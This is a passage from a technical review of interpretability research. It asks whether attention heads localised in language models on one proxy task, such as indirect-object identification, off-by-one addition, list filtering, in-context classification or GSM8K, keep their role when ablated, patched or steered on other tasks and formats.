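| Amplify the ten heads with the largest causal effects and halve three MLP blocks | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| Steer along a probe's direction at layer 17 | 85.4% | 7.0% |

Valid actions were about twice as common as invented ones, so even a low damage rate matters. For every 1,000 actions, the first intervention would repair about 29 and damage about 16. The second would repair about 14 and damage about 24, leaving the agent slightly worse off.

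Steering worked far better, but it does not identify components, because the probe predicts from the residual stream whether the action will be invented, and the intervention adds a vector to the whole stream at one position. The effect of steering also depended on the format. When Aghzal and colleagues changed the list of actions from JSON to a numbered list, the same vector repaired 58.1% of invented actions and damaged 7.0% of valid ones. These results rest on few cases, about 41 invented actions in the original format and 31 in the new one.

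#### Why localisation failed

Aghzal and colleagues could not construct the matched prompts that activation patching needs. When they removed the chosen action from the list, the model invented one only 38% of the time. The two versions of the prompt then led to different pages, so later steps were no longer comparable. The relevant part of the prompt also varied. In about half of the valid steps, the model had used the same page element before and could copy it from its history, so corrupting the list of actions did not change its choice.

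They conclude that the computation is spread over many components and positions. That is plausible, but their interventions were crude. They chose the ten heads by adding noise during valid actions, then amplified those heads to repair invented actions. The result therefore shows a failure of improvement transfer more than it proves that no small set of heads controls the choice.

The size of the answer set doesn't fully explain the contrast with the diagnosis codes. Both models wrote freely but had to choose from a list in the prompt. Saha Roy knew the alternatives at each character and looked for the heads behind the model's choice, while Aghzal and colleagues aimed to correct wrong choices, which is a harder test. Scoring the web agent's first divergent token against the listed alternatives might show whether its choices are easier to localise than its errors are to correct.

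### Separating the computation from the answer format

Separating the computation from the answer format requires varying each while holding the other fixed. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) come close to this design in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They gave 13 models the same addition and subtraction problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words, and used attribution patching to find the top 1% of MLP units in each format.

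The units for digits and English words had an average Jaccard index of 0.145, compared with about 0.005 by chance. The index was 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. Models with more overlap between digits and English tended to be more accurate in English (correlation 0.75).

However, changing the format made the problems much harder. Median accuracy fell from 87.4% in digits to 36.4% in English and 6.8% in Italian, so the low overlap may partly come from problems where the model failed to do the arithmetic. The experiment also changed the question's wording along with the answer, and it examined MLP units instead of attention heads.

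A test for heads could start with the reports used by Li and colleagues. The model would decide which state has more support and answer with "yes" or "no", with A or B, with the name of the state, or in a short sentence. The researcher would assign each letter to each state equally often, so that a head that favours A would not be mistaken for one involved in the judgement. A second task would use the same answer formats for a different computation, such as checking whether a particular report is in the list.

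The combinations distinguish heads that look the same in a single test:

| Type of head | Majority question, yes/no | Majority question, other formats | Different question, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs the reports | Matters | Matters | Does not matter |
| Produces "yes" or "no" | Matters | Does not matter | Matters |
| Needed for every task | Matters | Matters | Matters |

The researcher would search for heads using some of the formats, keep those that persist across them, and ablate those heads in a format left out of the search. The model would have to perform well in every format. The search would also have to cover tokens before the answer, since the model may weigh the reports there and choose only the wording at the last position.

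Requiring a head to appear on every list would be too strict. If a search finds a relevant head 80% of the time in each of five formats, and the errors are independent, the head has only a 33% chance of appearing on all five lists. Averaging each head's score over the formats would lose fewer relevant heads, but the researcher would need to check that a high average doesn't come from one format alone.

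## Components found on rule-based tasks and tested on other tasks

In several tests, including the one with strings of letters and written reports, researchers found attention heads on a task with an explicit rule and then ablated, patched or altered them on other tasks. The heads usually mattered again when the new task needed the same operation and the prompt had a similar layout. Changing the operation or the layout often weakened the result.

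### Two copying tasks that share most of their heads

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They first reproduced the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads, and then traced the circuit for a task called Colored Objects. The prompt in this task describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. In both tasks the model has to copy one of several candidates from the prompt, and a repeated word indicates which one. The repeated name in an indirect-object sentence is the candidate to avoid, whereas the repeated object in a colour question indicates which colour to choose.

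They traced each circuit with path patching, a form of activation patching in which a head's changed output reaches only a chosen later component. They kept the top 2% of heads at each stage of the search. The two circuits contained 32 different heads in total and shared 25 of them (78%), including heads that detect repetition and heads that copy the answer. The other seven heads act between these two steps or adjust the final scores. Four of them are in the indirect-object circuit, where three inhibition heads reduce the copying heads' attention to the wrong name and a negative head lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The other three are in the Colored Objects circuit and gather information from the question.

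Other pairs of tasks share far fewer components. On the task about the length of a war, GPT-2 Medium relied mainly on MLP blocks. Of the 18 components in that circuit, only three were also in the indirect-object circuit and four in the Colored Objects circuit.

#### Repairing the second task

GPT-2 Medium's answer to the colour question was always one of the three colours, but it was correct only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active on these prompts but spread their attention over all the colours, and patching them slightly improved the logit difference. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced the inhibition heads and the negative head to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. It was 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads and 78.1% when they changed only the negative head.

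The researcher has to know the wrong colours in advance, so this tests what the heads can do and is not a practical way to improve the model. The result for the negative head is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because pointing it at wrong answers was almost certain to help. The result for the inhibition heads is more informative, because much of their effect passed through the copying heads, as it does in the indirect-object circuit. The copying heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

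A researcher who only removed the inhibition heads would have concluded that they aren't needed for Colored Objects, and would have missed the large gain from redirecting them.

### A "+1" step in arithmetic, quizzes and ciphers

Merullo and colleagues searched for a circuit on each of two tasks, then compared the circuits. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) instead found attention heads on one task and ablated them on four others.

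In off-by-one addition, the prompt gives examples such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5" and then asks for 3+3, so the right answer is 7. Path patching on this task identified six heads, out of 672 in Gemma-2 9B, that carry the extra "+1". At the last equals sign, these heads attend to the answers in the earlier examples.

To ablate a head, Ye and colleagues replaced its output with the output it produced when the model was shown the same sums with ordinary answers. Ablating all six heads lowered accuracy on off-by-one addition from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Ablating six random heads had little effect. Zero ablation and mean ablation gave the same results. The heads are therefore needed for the extra step but not for addition itself. A fall in accuracy alone would have been much weaker evidence that they are specific to that step.

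The search also worked on prompts that did not reliably elicit the behaviour. Ye and colleagues used four examples per prompt in the search to save computing power, and 16 in the ablations. Accuracy with four examples was only 33%.

#### The same heads on four other tasks

Each of the other tasks adds a shift to something the model can already do:

- Off-by-two addition, in which 1+1=4.
- Shifted MMLU, in which the model answers a multiple-choice knowledge question with the letter after the correct one.
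- A Caesar cipher, in which the model replaces a letter with the one two places later in the alphabet.
- Addition in base 8, in which 25+16=43.

Ablating the six heads substantially lowered accuracy on all four tasks, and the model gave the unshifted answer more often. On Shifted MMLU, for example, it went back to choosing the correct letter, so it could still answer the questions.

Other heads also contributed on the tasks with letters, since accuracy after ablating the six heads was still 12% on Shifted MMLU and 36% on the cipher. Ye and colleagues then ablated three more heads as well, whose effects on off-by-one addition had been too small for their original cutoff, and accuracy fell to about zero on both tasks. They suggest that these three heads specialise in letters. A strict cutoff on a proxy task with numbers had excluded heads that matter for the same operation on letters.

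Base-8 addition shows why the model's accuracy on the second task also matters. The base-10 sum is also the correct base-8 answer when the last digits add up to less than 8. Otherwise the model has to change one or both digits of that sum. Ye and colleagues tested 100 prompts of each kind.

| Sum of the last digits | Change that base 8 requires | Prompts on which Gemma changed the right digits |
|---|---|---|
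| Below 8 | None | 93 |
| 8 or 9 | Both digits | 16 |
| 10 or more | Last digit only | 14 |

With the six heads ablated, Gemma gave the ordinary base-10 sum on all 300 prompts, so the heads cause its adjustments to that sum, including the unnecessary ones. Even with the heads intact, Gemma mostly cannot do base-8 addition. It seems to reuse a general shift where the task requires a conditional rule.

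All four tasks were built around a shift, so the experiment is better evidence of transfer to new material than to a new kind of operation. Ye and colleagues describe their result as one case and don't claim that the same heads would carry every function a prompt might define. They found similar heads in Llama-3 8B, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, but tested the other four tasks only in Gemma.

### Selecting items from a list

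*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and a wider range of tasks. Its original task gives the model a list of objects and then asks for the one in a certain category, such as fruit. The rule is fixed, but following it requires knowing what the objects are.

An attention head determines where to attend by comparing a query vector at the current token with key vectors at earlier tokens. The query works like a description of what to look for. Sharma and colleagues saved the heads' queries at the end of a prompt where the task was to pick the fruit from a list. They then substituted these queries at the end of a prompt with a different list, where the task was to pick the vehicle. If the queries encode the criterion "is a fruit", the model should now choose the fruit in the second list.

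Substituting the query of a single head often didn't change the answer, because other heads compensated. So Sharma and colleagues trained a mask to select as few heads as possible while making the substitution succeed. The mask selected 79 heads (fewer than 2% of the total), which they call filter heads. Substituting the queries of these heads succeeded in 86.3% of 512 test cases, while substituting those of 79 random heads never succeeded.

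#### Where transfer was weak

The same 79 heads were much less effective for some other criteria.

| Criterion for choosing an item | Successful substitutions |
|---|---|
| Category of object | 86.3% |
| Person's profession | 83.6% |
| Country of a landmark | 57.6% |
| Person's nationality | 50.4% |
| Rhymes with a given word | 4.1% |

Part of the drop in success on countries and nationalities seems to come from earlier stages of the computation. Starting the prompt with an instruction to recall each landmark's location raised the success rate to 67.0% for countries, and a similar instruction raised it to 62.5% for nationalities. The heads can select an item by nationality only if the model has already retrieved that nationality. The failure on rhymes suggests that the heads respond to meaning, not sound.

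All the results above come from prompts with the question after the list. Putting the question before the list had an even larger effect. The substitution almost never worked, although the model answered 99.3% of the original questions correctly in either order. Sharma and colleagues propose that when the question comes first, the model can mark each item as a match or not while processing it. To test this, they replaced the internal vectors of every item with vectors for the same item in a neutral text. Accuracy fell to 46.1% with the question first, but stayed at 96.1% with the question last. Two versions of a proxy task with the same rule, answers and accuracy can therefore lead a researcher to different components.

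Sharma and colleagues also tested whether heads found on one task worked on five others. Among four selection tasks, which require the model to choose an item, most substitutions succeeded at least 70% of the time. Only heads found on a version with lettered options transferred less well, perhaps because choosing a letter is simpler than naming the item. Heads found on counting worked to some extent on the selection tasks, but heads found on the selection tasks failed on counting.

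For the ablations, they used the heads found on each task and only prompts that the model had answered correctly.

| Task | Heads ablated | Accuracy without these heads | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Choose its letter | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Choose the first match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Choose the last match | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
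| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether there is a match | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

These figures measure how much each task depends on the heads selected for it, so they are not evidence of ablation transfer between tasks. They do help explain why substitution failed on the last two tasks. The model can count matches, or check whether there is one, almost as well without the heads that the search selected. It doesn't seem to handle all six tasks in the same way, although a person would probably group them all as filtering a list.

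### From synthesised proofs to reasoning benchmarks

Ye et al. and Sharma et al. wrote most of their test tasks to resemble the original task. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026), Nguyen, Dang and Inoue used established benchmarks to test the attention heads they found.

The proxy task is a logic puzzle made of letters. The prompt lists facts, such as "O is true", and rules, such as "If O then U", and asks whether some letter is true. The model writes a proof in a set format, and at each step it must choose a premise, decide whether to add another, and choose a rule. A program can generate the puzzles and their proofs, including altered versions in which a different choice is correct.

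Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching to score the attention heads for each choice. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the 30 highest-scoring of 1,024 heads just before the choice restored nearly all of the logit difference for premises and rules, and roughly 60% to 85% for the decision to stop adding premises.

For the ablations, Nguyen and colleagues combined small sets of heads that read the relevant facts or rules with sets that make the three choices, together about 3% of the heads in each model. They set these heads' outputs to zero throughout the prompt and the answer. As controls, they ablated a random 3% of heads and, separately, random heads from the same layers as the chosen ones.

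On new letter puzzles, ablating the chosen heads lowered the share of correct proof steps to between 0.0% and 0.3% in all four models. Ablating random heads had a much smaller effect. The chosen heads also mattered on ProntoQA, a set of true-or-false questions about invented creatures, and ProofWriter, a set of logic problems in simple English. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on ProntoQA and 33.3% on ProofWriter.

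| Model after ablation | ProntoQA: accuracy | ProntoQA: valid format | ProofWriter: accuracy | ProofWriter: valid format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 100% | 33.3% | 94.2% |
| phi-4 | 35.0% | 99.8% | 41.0% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.4% | 15.8% | 34.2% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | 2.8% | 33.3% | 1.3% |

In these results, the effects of ablation transferred strongly from letters to sentences. The prompts still asked for proofs in the symbolic format, but ablation did similar damage when the model wrote its reasoning in ordinary prose.

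#### How specific the heads are

Nguyen and colleagues checked the output format to find out whether the ablation had damaged reasoning or only the ability to write a proof. They counted an output as valid if every line fitted the template, regardless of content. Llama and phi-4 almost always passed, so malformed lines can't explain their low accuracy. The two Qwen models often broke the template, so their results don't distinguish the two kinds of damage.

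A model can pass the check without writing a complete proof. Llama passed on every ProntoQA problem, but it kept writing until it reached the length limit and never gave an answer, so it scored 0% on questions where guessing would give 50%.

The results for phi-4 are more informative because it usually finished. In one example, it applied rules that did not fit the premises, as one would expect if the heads choose rules. But it also wrote "pmpus", which does not appear in the problem, when the rule it cited led to "jompus". In a prose example, Nguyen and colleagues note that it could no longer read the information in the problem. Some of the heads may therefore be needed for general reading and copying from the prompt, which any proof requires.

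Nguyen and colleagues tested the heads on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. When they ablated the heads for only one of the three choices, Qwen3-8B and phi-4 lost about as little accuracy as when they ablated random heads, while Llama and Qwen3-4B lost more. Ablating all three groups together did more harm, though still less than on the logic benchmarks. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that removing all the reading heads at once leaves the model with few backups for processing the prompt. They conclude that the heads are particularly important for deduction but also contribute to other tasks.

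Even the smaller loss on MMLU does not show how specific the heads are to deduction, because errors accumulate over a long proof. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 82% of ten-step proofs without an error, but at 90% per step it completes only 35%. A modest general impairment could therefore lower scores sharply on ProntoQA and only slightly on a test with fewer dependent steps. Nguyen and colleagues also note that some of the loss on every benchmark may be a side effect of zero ablation.

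A better control would be a task that requires the model to find information in a long prompt but not to reason from it, such as the needle-in-a-haystack test. If ablating the deduction heads also ruined performance on that task, they would be better described as heads for reading the prompt.

### Moving a head's output into another prompt

*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, from June 2026, moved heads' outputs between prompts to test whether a head does the same computation on two tasks, which ablations can't show. It studied Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on five kinds of short question: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times.

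The study distinguishes four kinds of evidence about a head:

- Necessity: ablating the head damages the answers.
- Decodability: a simple classifier can tell from the head's output which computation the prompt requests.
- Repair: after an ablation, restoring the head's original output in the same prompt undoes the damage.
- Cross-prompt transfer: moving the output into a prompt that requests a different computation makes the model carry out the original one.

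The study ablated each head and chose those whose ablation hurt performance on one kind of question more than on any other. In Qwen, for example, ablating the top five heads for clock times lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on clock-time questions and by at most 0.486 on any other kind.

#### The matched controls

Suppose one prompt is "What time is three hours after 5:00?" and another is "What time is three hours before 5:00?" If moving a head's output from the "after" prompt to the "before" prompt raises the model's score for 8:00, the head may have carried the instruction to add, the answer, or general information about the first prompt. The study used four controls to separate these explanations.

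| Control | What stays the same | What an equally large effect would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Same computation | The requested operation | The output carries general context |
| Same answer | The answer, but not the operation | The output carries the answer |
| Matched random | The size of the change | Any change of that size would do |
| Same prompt | Everything | The procedure itself disturbs the model |

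A result counted as a transfer only if the intervention also changed which answer the model ranked first, rather than just slightly raising the expected answer's score.

For the top clock-time head in Qwen, restoring its output in the question repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it. Moving its output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but the rise was larger, at 1.338, when the source prompt requested the same computation as the target. The scores of impossible and wrongly formatted answers also rose. The output therefore seems to have carried general information about the source prompt. This head is in the first layer, where it can read only the token embeddings, so moving its output at every position may amount to mixing in some of the source prompt's text.

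Restoring any of seven other heads or sets of heads in the question also repaired most of the damage, but none transferred a computation cleanly. The score of the expected answer fell or barely changed in five cases, and in the other two it rose no more than in the controls. The full set of controls covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, and most results for heads are averages without confidence intervals.

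#### Could the test have found a transfer?

A negative result means little unless the method can detect transfer when it occurs, so the study included two positive controls. In Qwen, it averaged activations over worked examples of a comparison task and added the resulting vector to the model's activations on a prompt that did not specify the task. This raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80.0%. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison, however, adding the same vector never changed the answer.

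The other control used a very small transformer trained to add and subtract single digits. In one of three training runs, the model stored the requested operation in a compact form. In that run, the intervention overrode the prompt 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best random control. The models from the other two runs did not store the operation compactly, so they could not be used to test the method.

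Both controls altered the residual stream rather than the output of a head. They show that the method can work in principle, but not that it would detect a computation carried by a head in a full-size model when the prompt is for a different task. The study therefore concludes that some of the four kinds of evidence can be present without the others, and doesn't claim that portable computations are absent.

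Overriding an explicit request did work with the filter heads. Llama-3.3-70B answered with the fruit even though the instruction was to pick a vehicle. Sharma and colleagues also ruled out that the queries carried a particular answer, since the substitution still succeeded 80% of the time when the original list contained no fruit.

Several differences could explain why their result was positive. They chose heads for which the substitution worked, whereas the June 2026 study chose heads by ablation. They moved queries, so each head could apply the criterion to the new list, while a head's output already contains what it computed from the old prompt. They also changed 79 heads at once instead of at most five.

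The number of heads moved can greatly affect the result. Suppose ten heads each add 1 to the score of the operation the prompt calls for. In a subtraction prompt, subtraction leads by 10. Moving in one head's output from an addition prompt reduces the lead to 8, moving in five produces a tie, and moving in six changes the answer. A test that moves only a few heads could therefore miss a computation that many heads share. This doesn't easily explain the cases in which the score hardly changed, because each head moved should still have shifted it.

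#### Why two tasks can need a head that carries no reusable computation

The copying heads in GPT-2 Medium write "Mary" on an indirect-object sentence and "blue" on a colour question. Ablating them harms performance on both tasks because both require copying. Moving their output from the sentence to the colour question would transfer the name "Mary" but not the ability to copy, because that ability lies in the heads' weights, which are the same on every prompt.

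A head's output can also change with the instruction while its role stays the same. Ye and colleagues added the outputs of their "+1" heads to prompts such as "2=2" followed by "3=", and together these outputs raised the score of 4. When they used outputs from off-by-two prompts, the effects of several heads changed to match the new shift, and outputs from ordinary addition favoured 3. This suggests that the outputs carry the shift from one prompt to another, but Ye and colleagues measured changes in scores, so the result does not meet the June 2026 study's requirement that the answer change.

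A component's output or query may also combine the useful information with task details. Sharma and colleagues found that when the task was to find the first or last match, the queries transferred poorly to other tasks, even though many of the same heads were involved. They suggest that these queries mix the criterion with information about which match to choose.

Finally, a head may help to produce answers of a certain type. One head in layer 23 dominated the set chosen for arithmetic in Qwen. After this head was ablated, restoring its output while the model produced the answer repaired all of the damage, but restoring it while the model read the question repaired only 2%. When the model had to generate exact answers, ablation lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on arithmetic and by up to 10.0 on other questions, mostly about clock times. Both kinds of question have numerical answers,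 so their shared need for this head is not evidence that the model solves them in the same way.

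## Components found on ordinary datasets and tested on other datasets

Most datasets used to evaluate models have no simple rule that gives the answers. Whether a film review is positive is a matter of judgement, and a mathematics word problem requires reading, planning and calculation. A search on such a dataset can find attention heads that do any of these things. Whether those heads matter on a second dataset may therefore depend as much on what they do as on which dataset the researcher searched.

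### Recognising the labels and choosing between them

The clearest evidence comes from in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in the prompt. The prompt might contain eight film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a ninth review without a label. The model has to recognise which labels are possible (task recognition) and learn which reviews get which label (task learning). *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, by Yang, Cho and Inoue, scores every attention head on both.

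The scores use the vector a that a head writes at the last token of the prompt. Each label y has a direction u_y in the residual stream that raises its logit. Let P be the projection onto the space that these directions span. Then

recognition score = ‖P a‖

learning score = average of a · (u_correct − u_wrong) over the wrong labels, divided by ‖P a‖

Suppose two labels have perpendicular directions of length 1. A head that adds 3 to both logits scores 4.2 for recognition and 0 for learning, because it raises both logits equally. If a head instead adds 1 to the correct label's logit and subtracts 1 from the wrong label's logit, it scores 1.4 on both.

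A head that lowers both logits by 3 also scores 4.2 for recognition, because the score is the length of a vector, which is the same whether the logits rise or fall. The learning score doesn't depend on the size of the output, so a head with a tiny output can rank high if that output points in the right direction.

Yang and colleagues used seven datasets and six models from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families. SST-2 and MR contain film reviews, SUBJ contains sentences labelled as subjective or objective, and TREC contains questions labelled with one of six types. SNLI, RTE and CB contain pairs of statements labelled by whether one follows from the other. For each dataset, the team scored the heads on 50 prompts and kept the top 3% for each function.

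Ablations in Llama3-8B support the distinction. Ablating the recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Ablating the learning heads reduced that share by only about 10 points, but lowered accuracy by about 30 points. Scrambling the letters of the example texts left nothing to learn about the reviews. With these scrambled examples, ablating the learning heads had little effect, while ablating the recognition heads was still very damaging.

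#### Which of the two functions transfers

The researchers compared the lists for all 21 pairs of datasets. In every model, the recognition heads were largely consistent across datasets, while the learning heads varied widely.

The method guarantees some of this consistency, because the recognition score depends on the label words. SST-2 and MR have the same two labels, and SNLI, RTE and CB share "true" and "false". However, these overlaps affect only four of the 21 pairs, and a separate test avoids the problem by using prompts that combine two tasks with entirely different answers, naming a capital and giving an antonym, as in "France, big → Paris, small".

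| Comparison of the two tasks | Recognition heads | Learning heads |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index of the top heads | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Rank correlation over all heads | 0.84 | 0.30 |

The two recognition lists shared about half their entries. Recognition heads are mostly in late layers, but this explains little of the overlap. Two random lists, each containing 3% of Llama3-8B's heads and drawn only from its last ten layers, would share about a tenth of their entries. Ablating one task's recognition heads also harmed the other task, whereas ablating its learning heads had little effect on the other task.

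Yang and colleagues then ablated the recognition heads found on SST-2 while testing the models on the other six datasets. In the three Llama models, both accuracy and the share of valid labels fell to nearly zero on RTE, CB and MR, and fell less on TREC and SNLI. The two Qwen models showed a similar pattern with smaller effects. In Yi-34B, by contrast, the ablation did serious damage on SNLI rather than on MR.

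The results for RTE and CB are good evidence that ablation effects transfer, since their labels differ from those of SST-2. The other results are hard to predict from dataset similarity. MR has the same labels and prompt template as SST-2, but Yi-34B's performance fell only a little on MR. CB and SNLI share a template and all three labels, but the Llama models' performance fell much more on CB.

The heads also don't recognise every kind of label. Ablating the recognition heads found with the original label words had little effect when the researchers replaced those words with digits, such as 0 for "negative" and 1 for "positive". General damage to the model from ablation is therefore an unlikely explanation for the other results, but a researcher who chose a dataset with numbered labels might have found different heads.

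The SST-2 test covered only recognition heads, so the evidence that learning heads transfer poorly comes from the overlap between datasets and from the prompts about capitals and antonyms.

Which type of head is more useful depends on the target task. Yang and colleagues added the average outputs of each type to the model's activations on prompts without examples. The recognition heads' outputs raised classification accuracy more in most models, while the learning heads' outputs helped more with writing a film review with a given sentiment. A search for heads that restore accuracy on a classification dataset would therefore tend to select heads that are less useful for open-ended writing.

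### Finding mathematics heads by ablating groups

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, by Bair, Xu, Sun and Kolter, looks for the heads responsible for broader capabilities, such as mathematics and programming. It measures accuracy on a benchmark, which takes a lot of compute. Testing the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B one at a time would require 1,024 evaluations, so the method ablates random groups of heads and infers each head's effect from the results.

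Suppose that ablating heads A and B together costs 28 points of accuracy, ablating A and C costs 29, and ablating B and C costs nothing. If the effects add, A alone accounts for about 28.5 points. With far more heads than tests, many combinations of effects would fit the results equally well, so the method assumes that only a few heads matter. It uses a form of regression called the Lasso, which chooses the effects x_j that minimise

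(1 / 2M) · Σ_i (y_i − β − Σ_j Φ_ij x_j)² + λ · Σ_j |x_j|

Here M is the number of tests, y_i is the accuracy in test i, and β is the estimated accuracy without ablation. Φ_ij is 1 if test i ablated head j and 0 otherwise. The last term penalises nonzero effects, so most estimates become exactly zero. The method selects the heads with the most negative effects.

Bair and colleagues ran 100 tests on Llama-3.1-8B using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each test ablated about 20 heads, and the groups were balanced so that each head was ablated about twice. They then ablated the top five heads and measured accuracy on the full datasets. They repeated the search on Arithmetic, a dataset of short calculations.

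| Five heads ablated in Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | Arithmetic | Average of four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found on GSM8K | −40.6 | −60.2 | −1.0 |
| Found on Arithmetic | −37.2 | −67.2 | −0.2 |
| Random | −6.0 | +0.9 | −1.1 |

The figures are changes in percentage points, from starting scores of 78.5% on GSM8K and 85.3% on Arithmetic. Ablating the heads found on either dataset greatly lowered accuracy on the other. Ablating the mathematics heads lowered scores on the general benchmarks (HellaSwag, BoolQ, ARC Challenge and MMLU) no more than ablating random heads did. Mean ablation gave similar results. Programming heads also transferred, but with smaller effects. Ablating the heads found on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, lowered accuracy by 11.7 points on MBPP and by 15.9 points on HumanEval, another programming benchmark.

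#### Why the mathematics heads transferred

Two of the five heads found on GSM8K were also among those found on Arithmetic, and ablating only those two lowered GSM8K accuracy by 35 points. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) had earlier found that one of these heads tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. The heads probably transfer because both datasets require the model to read the numbers it is about to combine.

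Results from smaller models fit this explanation. The table shows accuracy before and after ablating the five heads found on GSM8K.

| Model | Heads on both lists | GSM8K | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 78.5% → 37.8% | 85.3% → 25.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | 65.7% → 24.8% | 68.3% → 14.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 32.9% → 10.1% | 51.7% → 49.7% |

In the smallest model, the heads found on GSM8K mattered for word problems but hardly at all for short calculations. They may help the model process the problem text or write a long solution. Searching with the same proxy dataset can therefore find heads with different functions in different models.

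The heads may be less specific to mathematics than the general benchmarks suggest. Bair and colleagues first excluded "universal" heads, whose ablation harms many tasks. Ablating one such head in Llama-3.1-8B lowered mathematics scores by 81 points on average and general benchmark scores by 38. The general benchmarks are also multiple-choice, so they wouldn't reveal whether the remaining heads are needed for any long written solution. This is unlikely for the two larger models, given their results on Arithmetic, but remains possible for the smallest.

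The rest of each list is also unreliable. With 100 tests, on average only a third of the top five heads for GSM8K were also in the top five found by testing every head separately. With 300 tests, just over half were. Bair and colleagues think this is because only two heads have a large effect, so noise largely determines which others make the list.

### One head for multiple-choice knowledge tests

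In small models, a search using a knowledge test can find an attention head that has little to do with that knowledge. Bair and colleagues searched for heads using WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.2-1B, the same first-layer head ranked first for all three subjects.

| Test | Llama-3.2-1B | Without that head |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 56.5% | 26.0% |
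| WMDP chemistry | 43.6% | 26.0% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 36.4% | 22.4% |
| MMLU | 45.9% | 24.6% |
| ARC Challenge | 38.1% | 38.0% |

Guessing would give about 25% on each test. The drop on MMLU shows that the head matters for ordinary knowledge questions as well as those in WMDP, and the result on ARC Challenge shows that the model can answer some science questions without it. A researcher who looked only at the three WMDP subjects might conclude that the head stores hazardous knowledge.

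The answer format probably explains the difference. By default, LM Eval, the evaluation software that Bair and colleagues used, has the model choose a letter from a list of answers in the prompt on WMDP and MMLU. On ARC Challenge, it compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer. The head may therefore help connect an answer to its letter. Bair and colleagues also suggest that the head helps the model handle the format, and they found two similar heads in Llama-3.2-3B.

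They found no such head in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating its top five heads for each WMDP subject lowered the score on that subject by only 0.5 to 3.2 points. A test of transfer between subjects could therefore give a strong positive result in a small model but not in a larger one.

### Using heads selected for another task

The studies above ablated heads. In *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether heads selected for one task are good places to intervene on another. Their 57 tasks ranged from news classification and question answering to translating single words and picking a word from a list.

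For each task, they averaged every head's output at the last token over 50 prompts, each with ten worked examples. These averages form the task embedding. They then gave the model prompts without examples and moved each head's output towards its average:

new output = (1 − α) · original output + α · average output

They learned a separate α between 0 and 1 for each head by gradient descent. Most values ended up close to 0 or 1, so they counted a head as selected if its α was above 0.5. Replacing the outputs of the selected heads with their averages raised Llama-3.1-8B's mean accuracy over the 57 tasks from 9.9% to 88.9%. Replacing the outputs of the other heads lowered it to 3.7%.

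In the cross-task test, the questions and the task embedding always came from the evaluation task. Only the heads were selected using a different task, so any change in accuracy was due to the choice of heads.

| Evaluation task | Own selection | Best selection from another task | Worst selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the adjective from five words | 94.3% | Adjective from three words (96.7%) | Verb from three words (3.3%) |
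| Pick the verb from five words | 98.1% | Verb from three words (98.6%) | Adjective from three words (1.0%) |
| Pick the alphabetically first of five words | 84.8% | First of three (42.4%) | Last of five (5.7%) |
| Pick the alphabetically last of five words | 39.0% | Last of three (31.4%) | First of five (0.0%) |
| Translate English to French | 81.2% | English to German (80.7%) | Name a person's instrument (34.0%) |
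| Translate English to German | 68.2% | English to French (71.4%) | Name the previous item (23.6%) |
| Translate English to Spanish | 82.9% | English to French (84.4%) | Name a person's instrument (39.1%) |

Park and colleagues report results for 19 evaluation tasks in Llama-3.1-8B. For every task, the highest accuracy came from heads selected for that task or a closely related one. In nine cases, the heads from a related task did better than the task's own. Some selections also worked on seemingly unrelated tasks. For example, the heads selected for translation into French gave 100% accuracy on writing the first letter of a word in lower case.

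Task similarity was a poor predictor of which task would give the worst selection of components. For all 12 tasks that involved picking a word by type or alphabetical order, the worst or joint worst selection came from a task with the same format but the opposite rule. The pattern was the same in Mixtral-8x7B, but in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B the worst selections came mostly from unrelated tasks, such as naming a person's occupation or picking the first word in a list.

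Park and colleagues conclude that tasks share important heads when they are similar but not otherwise. However, picking an adjective and picking a verb are similar in most respects. Also, a model that merely lacked the right heads should get about 20% right by guessing among five words, so accuracy of 1% to 6% suggests that the selection pushed the model towards a wrong answer.

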